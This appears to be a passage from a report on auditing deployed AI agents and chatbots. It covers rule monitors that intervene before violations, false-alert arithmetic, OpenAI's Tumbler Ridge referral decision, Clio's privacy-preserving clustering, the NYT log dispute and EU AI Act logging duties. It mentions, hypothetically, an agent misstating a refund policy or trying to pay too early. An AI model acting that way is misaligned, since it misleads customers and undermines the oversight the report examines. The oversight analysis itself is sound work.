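A second experiment used invented traces of random animals, shapes and colours, so that models could not guess what usually comes next. Models had to decide whether one event eventually followed another, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, and their answers became nearly random. The strongest models stayed accurate on this simple rule but became less accurate on a rule with 16 alternative paths. Accuracy also fell as models had to check more rules at once, from 1 to 20. Neither more precise wording nor adding the logical formula to the prompt reliably helped.

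The models in the study, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, so current judges may handle longer gaps. But the retailer has little reason to rely on that for rules it can state exactly. A program can check for two refunds on one order with very little computation, even if they are weeks and thousands of log entries apart.

TRAC can also act before a violation. In a third experiment, the monitor sampled possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk was too high, it chose the best of five new outputs, added a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or used the output of a second copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these responses reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The best response varies,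 so an operator would have to test them on its own agent. The operator should also log the output that the monitor replaced. Otherwise an auditor will see only the corrected version and cannot count how often the agent tried to pay too early.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

A monitor with good accuracy figures can still produce mostly false alerts when the fault it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose the agent misstates the refund policy in 0.1 percent of the retailer's interactions, or 1,000 a month. A monitor flags 90 percent of these (its sensitivity, or recall) and leaves 99 percent of the faultless interactions unflagged (its specificity).

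| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy misstated | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Policy stated correctly | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor raises 10,890 alerts, of which 900, or 8.3 percent, are correct. The other 9,990 are false alarms. The monitor wrongly flags only 1 percent of the cases without the fault, but there are 999 times as many of those as cases with it. At two minutes per alert, reviewers would spend 363 hours a month checking the alerts.

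Specificity has the largest effect on this workload. If it rose to 99.5 percent, there would be 5,895 alerts, 15 percent of them correct. Raising sensitivity from 90 to 100 percent would find 100 more faults but leave the number of false alerts unchanged.

The retailer could instead have a second monitor, such as a language-model judge, read only the alerts. Suppose the judge keeps 90 percent of the correct alerts and removes 95 percent of the false ones. About 1,310 alerts would remain, and 62 percent of them would be correct. The number of missed faults would rise from 100 to 190, because the judge would discard 90 correct alerts. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the first monitor would remove fewer of the false alerts.

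### Working back from alerts to the true rate

An auditor who receives only the number of alerts may want to estimate how often the agent really misstated the policy. The share of interactions that the monitor flagged, p, includes correct and false alerts:

p = r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp)

Here r is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

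r = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With 10,890 alerts, p is 0.01089, so

r = (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

The correction recovers the true rate because the auditor knows the exact specificity. If the auditor assumes 98.9 percent instead of 99 percent, the result is

r = (0.01089 + 0.989 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.989 − 1) = −0.00011 / 0.889 ≈ −0.00012.

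This would mean about −124 misstated policies a month, which is impossible. If the auditor assumes 99.1 percent, the estimate is 0.21 percent, more than twice the true rate.

Few operators know their monitor's specificity this precisely. To measure a specificity of 99 percent to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, people would have to check the monitor's results on about 38,000 interactions without the fault. To measure it to within 0.01 points, they would have to check 3.8 million, more than the retailer handles in three months.

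Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the agent began to misstate the policy twice as often, the monthly alerts would rise from 10,890 to 11,780. If the agent's behaviour stayed the same but an update lowered the monitor's specificity to 98.9 percent, the alerts would rise to 11,889. An auditor who sees alerts go up by 8 or 9 percent cannot tell from the totals which happened. The retailer should record the monitor's version and threshold with every alert and, whenever it changes the monitor, run the old and new versions on the same set of past records.

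Reading a random sample of the alerts is often a better use of time. If reviewers read 500 and find that 41 are correct, they can estimate that about 890 of the month's alerts are correct without knowing the specificity. Sampling is much less informative about missed faults, because only about one in 9,900 of the interactions without an alert contains a misstated policy. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them could expect to find about one.

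### OpenAI's estimates of distress among users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, which is an example of reporting rates for rare events.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
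| Possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For every million weekly users, this comes to about 1,500 with indicators of suicidal planning or intent and 700 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups can overlap. The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs, which the figure for users leaves out.

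OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond, then used them to measure real traffic. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. OpenAI calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially, and notes that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers for events this rare. In a footnote, it makes the same base-rate argument as the refund example, using a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for that disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

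The post does not state the detector's sensitivity or specificity, or whether the percentages are raw or corrected. OpenAI may well have corrected them for detector error, but outsiders cannot check this or apply the Rogan–Gladen formula themselves. A detector with a specificity of 99.93 percent would flag 0.07 percent of users even if none had any symptoms. Counting users instead of messages can increase the error. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a single flagged message is enough to count the user. Someone who sends 100 messages a week then has about a 0.1 percent chance of being wrongly counted that week.

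OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 percent in real conversations about suicide. It gives no starting rate, so readers cannot work out how many such responses remained. On a separate test, the new model scored 91 percent and the previous one 77 percent, but OpenAI chose especially difficult conversations for the test, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Clinicians agreed on whether a response was good 71 to 77 percent of the time.

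OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its guides and tools will change. Its April 2026 post on community safety covers violence as well as self-harm but gives no new rates for either.

### From an alert to a human decision

The April post describes what happens after an alert about possible violence. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. OpenAI closes the account if the violation is serious enough for a ban, and the user can appeal. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

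Each step can go wrong separately. The detector can miss a conversation, a reviewer can misread it, and the company can set its threshold for calling the police too high or too low. To find out which happened, an investigator needs the original alert, the text the reviewer saw, the criteria in force that day and the reasons for the decision. A transcript of the user's chat would not contain these records, which are about people at OpenAI.

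### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students, and one was an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI confirmed in a statement, reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), that it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered a referral. It decided against one because the activity did not appear to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI said the threshold for referrals is high because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

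Bloomberg's *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* adds a Wall Street Journal account based on anonymous sources, who said that over several days the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. They said about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* reports that a Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) officer confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force only after the shooting.

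This alert reached people who discussed it, unlike the missed alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. The detector had already found the account, so a more sensitive one would not have helped. OpenAI's decision depended on its threshold for involving the police and on how staff applied it.

It is less clear what a referral would have achieved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that police already knew the attacker had a history of mental health issues and had once removed guns from her home, which were later returned. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence at the University of Ottawa, called the lack of a referral a missed opportunity. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned against making AI companies a private surveillance arm of the police.

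A lower threshold would also bring back the base-rate problem. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a credible threat shows only in patterns across several sessions. A monitor that looks for such patterns has to link a user's conversations over time, which means keeping more of them. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, adds that biases in the monitors' training data could lead them to flag minority groups disproportionately. Specificity would then differ between groups, and a single average would hide the difference.

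The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. To judge the threshold fairly, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI banned for similar content in 2025 and how many of those users later harmed anyone. Without these numbers, they can't estimate how many police visits a lower threshold would have caused for each attack it might have prevented.

### What changed after the shooting

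In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". It points out that OpenAI's safety post, published a few days later, does not mention Tumbler Ridge.

That post keeps the standard of an imminent and credible risk but describes the criteria as flexible. Reviewers can refer a case even if the user has not explicitly discussed a target, a method and a time. The June 2025 decision was based mainly on the lack of credible or imminent planning, so the new wording might lead to a different result in a similar case. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria, so outsiders cannot test whether it would.

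Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to automatically end conversations that show signs that someone is fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several conversations end this way. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that teenagers will receive less practical information about weapons even when a question appears harmless.

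OpenAI also disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, and no breakdown by country or outcome. The figure shows that OpenAI now refers cases regularly, but not whether its judgement has improved. A rise in the next quarter could come from more users, more violent conversations, a more sensitive detector or a lower threshold.

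Canadian authorities have asked for more than totals. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner requested information about OpenAI's policies and its systems' interactions with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The company did not comply, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September, which OpenAI is challenging in court. The province has also sued OpenAI in California. The attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the chats, Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. She has since asked the federal government to change criminal law to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

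The figures OpenAI publishes regularly are also totals. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026, along with 126,597 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such cases. None of these figures shows how many alerts OpenAI's monitors raised or how many were wrong.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and data. The report would be most useful if it gave the number of alerts, human reviews, bans and referrals for the same period, and the share at each stage that reviewers found to be mistaken. Readers could then calculate the precision of the alerts. They would also need results from a random check of conversations that raised no alert to estimate what the monitors missed.

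## What is withheld or deleted to protect users, and what does that cost?

To check a random sample of conversations that raised no alert, reviewers have to read messages from people nobody suspects of anything, and many of those messages are private. In a court memorandum, OpenAI (2025) said that people use ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting an intimate letter to a partner, asking about immigration status and managing personal finances. A shop's support agent also receives personal details. For example, a customer may explain a late return by mentioning a hospital stay, which a payment log would not contain.

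Removing a user's name does not always conceal their identity. Rao and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues, who point out that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help a third party identify its user. Someone who knows that a neighbour returned a wheelchair last Tuesday might recognise her conversation with the retailer's agent.

Companies protect users in several ways, and each one makes some later question harder to answer:

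| Protection | Question about the refund that becomes unanswerable |
|---|---|
| Not recording text | What did the agent tell the customer about opened packaging? |
| Redaction | Did one customer receive two refunds, if the log masks every name and order number? |
| Short retention | What did the agent say, if the customer complains after the deletion date? |
| No retention by the provider | Does the retailer's copy match what the model produced? |
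| Restricted access | Would an outsider read the conversation the way the company does? |
| Aggregates only | What happened in this conversation, and how common are rare faults? |

### Text, redaction and deletion

The strongest protection is not to record the text at all, which is OpenTelemetry's default. But investigators then cannot recover the conversation from the retailer's logs.

Redaction keeps the text and masks details such as names and phone numbers. If a redaction program catches 99 percent of identifying details and its misses are independent, at least one detail survives in 9.6 percent of conversations that contain ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). A stricter program would miss fewer but might also mask the order number, which the auditor needs to find the payment. The retailer can reduce this problem by replacing each customer and order with a code that stays the same in every log.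 The auditor could then see that one customer received two refunds without learning who it was. However, a customer's conversations accumulate under one code, which makes the person easier to recognise.

In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, OpenAI argues that removing names, contact details and numeric identifiers from ChatGPT logs still leaves private text that identifies no one, such as a user's trading strategy. The publishers allege that the redaction removed too much. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports that their filings describe billions of redactions that hid the names of news outlets and journalists and made the logs harder to search. If so, the redaction hid the words the publishers most needed to find their own articles.

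Short retention can delete an interaction's text before the customer complains, and daily coverage figures do not show this loss. Suppose the retailer records text for 95 percent of interactions and deletes it after 30 days, and 40 percent of refund complaints arrive later than that. The text will still exist for only about 57 percent of disputed refunds when the customer complains (0.95 × 0.60). Retention periods vary with the product, the contract and sometimes the model, and the law sets minimum periods for some systems. The retailer's copy and the provider's copy can therefore expire on different dates, so an auditor should ask for both at once.

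Text that a company has kept may also be hard to use. OpenAI compresses ChatGPT conversations before moving them to long-term storage, which leaves only a little metadata searchable, such as the date. The company says that finding every mention of The New York Times would require decompressing and processing billions of conversations.

### No-retention agreements and restricted access

Under a no-retention agreement, the provider answers a request without keeping the text. This protects a business that does not want a second copy of its customers' messages on the provider's servers. In the refund case, it would leave the retailer's log as the only full record of the model's answers. An auditor could no longer compare two copies, the method Dai and colleagues used to expose altered records. If the provider also does not return the model's raw reasoning, no one has a copy of it.

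These agreements also limit safety monitoring. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built to study how people use its models. Anthropic also uses it for safety investigations, but excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with "Zero Retention" agreements. If several of these organisations had the same problem, the tool would not reveal the pattern, and each would have to find its own cases.

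Restricted access preserves the evidence but limits who can read it. At Anthropic, a small number of designated staff may review conversations that its systems have flagged for breaking its usage policy. Outsiders must trust those staff unless the company or a court lets someone else look. A summary of the conversations is a poor substitute because, as Shi and DiFranzo note, it can leave out the evidence a person needs to challenge a decision.

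### How Clio turns conversations into groups

Clio lets analysts study large numbers of conversations without reading them. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract features.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It has instructions to leave out private information. Ordinary code records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
2. **Cluster.** Another model converts the answers to one question into lists of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups answers that are close together.
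3. **Suppress small groups.** The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again leaving out private details.
5. **Check for private details.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

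Clio also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from "writing assistance" to narrower topics. Its first step might turn the refund conversation into "customer requests a refund for an opened product". An analyst would see only the group that the conversation joined, not the 180 euros or the customer's reasons. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a month of the retailer's interactions would have cost about $490 at those prices.

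In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, Clio placed 94 percent under the correct one of 20 topics, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On artificial conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84 percent. The researchers think this was partly because the model that wrote the test data was reluctant to produce such text. People who checked 200 real conversations against Clio's summaries judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate.

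To check privacy, the Clio paper traced 5,000 real conversations through each step and found no private information in the final groups. The result is encouraging, but a test of that size would probably miss a leak that occurs once in a million conversations. Clio also gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is difficult to provide for free-text descriptions.

The larger limitation comes from Clio's method, which finds patterns across many conversations. It is therefore not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, which lets it investigate small groups that its published results leave out. Authorised staff can also link results to individual accounts. Anthropic used Clio this way to find a network of automated accounts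 producing keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

### Independent studies of Claude conversations

In August 2026 Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reported on a pilot that gave outsiders results from the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and the teams received only groupings and counts. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

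Errors in the questions were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind the results. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than the Claude conversations, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

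Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that staff reviewed every group before sharing it and redacted or removed 1.9 percent of Stanford's groups, 3.3 percent of Oxford's and 1.8 percent of METR's. These groups covered 3.0 to 4.3 percent of conversations. Where the results described misuse, Anthropic withheld only how users had got around its safeguards, and it briefly explained each change to the researchers. It also removed all of Oxford's results for one question because it suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading descriptions. The pilot excluded business customers, so it would not have covered a retailer's refund agent.

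Anthropic also warns researchers against using the groups to measure how common harms are. The model tends to name a problem even when there is hardly one, and a group's description can sound worse than its typical conversation. For example, a correct answer without caveats may be grouped under "overconfidence". The 2024 accuracy tests covered topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings. At the retailer, those tests would support a finding that customers often ask about refunds, but not that the agent often misleads them.

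A laboratory at Imperial College London tested the privacy protections by spending two weeks trying to identify users from the results. It identified no one, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an attack on a local copy of Clio could leak private facts from artificial medical chats, and they dispute that the audit rules out such leaks. Anthropic considers these attacks possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will also hide more of the rare problems.

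*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues that OpenAI published, automatically sorted conversations into categories defined in advance. Fixed categories are easier to compare over time than Clio's groups, which differ between runs on the same data. But a classifier cannot count a problem that nobody has thought to define. Anthropic recommends classifiers for measuring how common something is, and Clio's groups for understanding what each category contains.

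### How 400 harmful conversations disappear

Suppose the refund agent wrongly tells some customers with faulty goods that they can't have a refund because they opened the packaging. This happens in 400 of the month's 1,000,000 interactions, or 0.04 percent. The retailer publishes only groups of at least 1,000:

| Group | Interactions | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 520,000 | Yes |
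| Other refunds and returns | 310,000 | Yes |
| Product advice | 169,600 | Yes |
| Refunds for faulty goods wrongly refused | 400 | No |

Readers who know the monthly total can subtract the published groups from it and see that 400 interactions are missing, but they can't tell what happened in them. If the retailer instead merges small groups into larger ones, as Anthropic sometimes does, the table will show 310,400 refunds and returns, and nothing will appear to be missing.

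Sampling raises the effective threshold. If the retailer analyses a random quarter of its interactions, the sample will include about 100 of the 400 cases. With the same minimum of 1,000, the fault would have to occur about 4,000 times a month to appear. Breaking the results down by language or product could hide the fault even if it occurred more often than that. Quarterly reports based on all interactions would show the fault, because three months would contain 1,200 cases, but only after the agent had misled those customers.

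The retailer could also add random noise to small counts before publishing them. Differential privacy, a mathematical form of this idea, limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. If each customer appears once and the privacy parameter is 0.1, adding or removing a customer changes the probability of any published figure by at most about 10.5 percent. Standard noise at this setting would put the published count within 30 of the true one 95 percent of the time, so readers would see that the problem affected about 400 customers.

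For this, the retailer first needs an accurate count. A classifier as accurate as the policy monitor in the earlier example would give a count of about 10,356, roughly 26 times the true figure, because of false alarms. People would have to check a sample of the flagged conversations, so even a report of totals alone may require someone to read private text.

### The New York Times case against OpenAI

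In the publishers' case, OpenAI's promise to delete text conflicted with the court's demand for evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because of privacy laws. The publishers had argued that the volume of deleted conversations was significant.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon "long-standing privacy norms". *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already set aside.

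The two sides then disputed what the publishers could read. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and finally agreed to 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search that sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers wanted all of it, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample with identifying details removed.

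OpenAI called this one of the largest transfers of private personal information a US district court had ever ordered. It argued that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. It also pointed out that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chat logs. It cited a 2010 article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on how people can often be identified from supposedly anonymous data. Ohm's argument applies to any company that releases such data, including OpenAI.

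The publishers also saw the unrelated conversations as evidence. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the new use harms the market for the original. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that conversations on other subjects could help show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers' work. A set containing only copied articles could not show how much of ChatGPT's use involves copying.

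On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld the orders, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He relied on the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order that restricts use of the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages. That reasoning is weak when applied to someone who deleted a chat and expected it to be gone. According to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, OpenAI said the publishers could search the data but copy or print only what was directly relevant. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied.

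In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Later logs could not replace them because the filter changed ChatGPT's output.

The publishers asked for sanctions in July. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegations that OpenAI deleted logs and concealed, for two years, tools that could search ChatGPT outputs for the publishers' content. The second allegation conflicts with OpenAI's account of how hard its stored chats are to search. An OpenAI spokesperson called the claims "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people unconnected with the case, according to MTSU's *News outlets urge judge to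 sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that the sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats.

In the public version of its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, OpenAI asks the court to decide the publishers' cases without a trial. That decision was still pending in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

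### Access on request, purpose limits and selective retention

OpenAI's rejected proposal, a form of access on request, would have used search terms and matching runs of words to find relevant conversations, and analysed the rest through classifiers and other data that do not reveal the text. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations were specifically relevant. On that estimate, a sample of 20 million would contain 200 to 1,200 such conversations, and at least 19,998,800 would have stayed private.

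This works well when the investigator knows what to look for. A customer who disputes the 180 euros can give an order number, and the retailer can release that one conversation. But an auditor who does not know about the fault behind the 400 wrongful refusals cannot choose search terms for it, and matching runs of words would also miss refusals that the agent phrased differently. The auditor would need to read about 7,500 random conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 400 (1 − 0.9996⁷⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and nearly all of those conversations would be from customers unaffected by the fault.

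Purpose limits let an organisation keep records for one use while forbidding other uses. They matter especially for employees, because minimum group sizes protect them poorly. If eight supervisors share 20,000 approvals equally, a table of approvals by supervisor would have 2,500 records behind each row. It would pass a minimum of 1,000 records, even though each row describes one person. To prevent this, a minimum has to count people as well as records, as Clio's does.

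The retailer could promise to use approval times only to audit its oversight, not to set pay or discipline staff. But a complete ban on acting on the results would be hard to defend if the audit found that one supervisor had approved hundreds of refunds unread. A more workable rule would give the auditor coded staff numbers, reveal a name only after a defined finding, and let the supervisor respond. Such rules bind the retailer, but a court can still demand the records for another purpose. The retailer can prevent that only by deleting the records before any duty to preserve them begins.

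The retailer can limit the conflict by choosing which text to keep. It could delete most text after 30 days but keep the text of three groups of conversations for longer: any that a customer disputes, all 20,000 that led to a refund above 150 euros, and a random 1 percent of the other 980,000. Not counting disputed conversations, it would keep 29,800, or about 3 percent of the month's total. If none of the 400 wrongful refusals led to a large refund, the random sample would contain about four of them, with a 98 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). Reviewers would still have to read the sample's 9,800 conversations to find them, which would take about 163 hours a month at one minute each.

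## What must be recorded and handed over by law?

Under that plan, the retailer would delete most of its conversation text after 30 days. The EU AI Act allows this, because its record-keeping rules cover only high-risk AI systems and a refund agent is very unlikely to be one. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. Annex I adds AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The retailer must tell customers they are talking to an AI system, but that duty does not require it to keep a log.

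But suppose the retailer buys AI software that scores the eight supervisors on their approvals and recommends one for promotion. Annex III covers systems that evaluate workers' performance or inform promotion decisions, so the supplier and the retailer would probably both have record-keeping duties.

### From logging to an authority's request

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
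| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months; report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
| 21 | Provider | Give an authority access to the logs under its control after a reasoned request |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days |

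Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, sets a different minimum. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

The words "under their control" matter most when the provider and the deployer are different companies. If the retailer runs the promotion software on its own servers, the supplier may have no logs to hand over in response to an Article 21 request. The authority would then have to use its general market-surveillance powers to get the logs from the retailer.

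Article 72 creates a similar problem for the supplier, which must systematically collect data on how the software performs. Deployers "may" provide this data but are not required to, so the supplier needs a contract that obliges the retailer to share it. Police and other law enforcement deployers do not have to share sensitive operational data.

Article 73 shortens the reporting deadline to ten days for a death and to two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

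An incident report can still arrive after the logs have been deleted. Suppose a system makes a faulty recommendation on 10 January 2028 and the supplier deletes the logs exactly six months later, on 10 July. If the supplier learns of the resulting serious incident on 30 June and reports it on 15 July, the last permitted day, the authority will receive the report five days after the deletion. The supplier can prevent this by suspending deletion as soon as it learns of the incident.

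### The new dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26. That part now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

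*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* quotes the official reason for the delay, which is that standards, other guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that high-risk systems already in service on the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the retailer starts using the promotion software in November 2027 and its design does not change significantly afterwards, the logging duties may never apply.

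The date from which people can demand an explanation is less clear. Article 86 gives someone affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to learn what role the AI system played. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* interprets this right as having applied since 2 August 2026, 16 months before employers must have the logs that could support an explanation. But Article 86 relies on the definition of a high-risk system in Article 6, and Article 6 is in the postponed part of the Act. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until that part applies. The same argument could be made about Articles 72 and 73, which are also outside the postponed part.

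### How little Article 12 fixes

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for logging: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to support the provider's monitoring after sale, and to help deployers monitor operation. It does not mention prompts, outputs, model versions or approvals. The interaction-trace proposal described earlier interprets these purposes more broadly, but under the text, providers decide which events are relevant.

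Remote biometric identification is the exception. This means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a street with a watchlist. Logs for such systems must include at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the results.

Even with these fields, an auditor could not answer some basic questions. Suppose a police system scans 100,000 faces in a day and reports 40 matches, and officers reject 35 of them. The minimum log would contain the 40 images and the officers' identities, but it would not need to contain the officers' verdicts or the number of faces scanned. An auditor therefore could not calculate that officers had rejected 87.5 percent of the matches, or estimate how many people on the watchlist the system had missed. The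 log could include the verdicts and a count of faces scanned without the serious intrusion of storing the other 99,960 faces.

### What the draft standards add

Two standards are meant to fill in the details: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European draft connects it to the AI Act. If the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow it comply with the corresponding legal requirements.

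The draft in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) makes risk the main basis for deciding what to log. It groups the triggers for a log entry into three kinds:

- **Operation:** for example, a software error, an unusual input or a user's request.
- **Automated monitoring:** for example, signs of bias, an attack or a change in the model's performance.
- **Human oversight:** for example, a person's decision to override the system.

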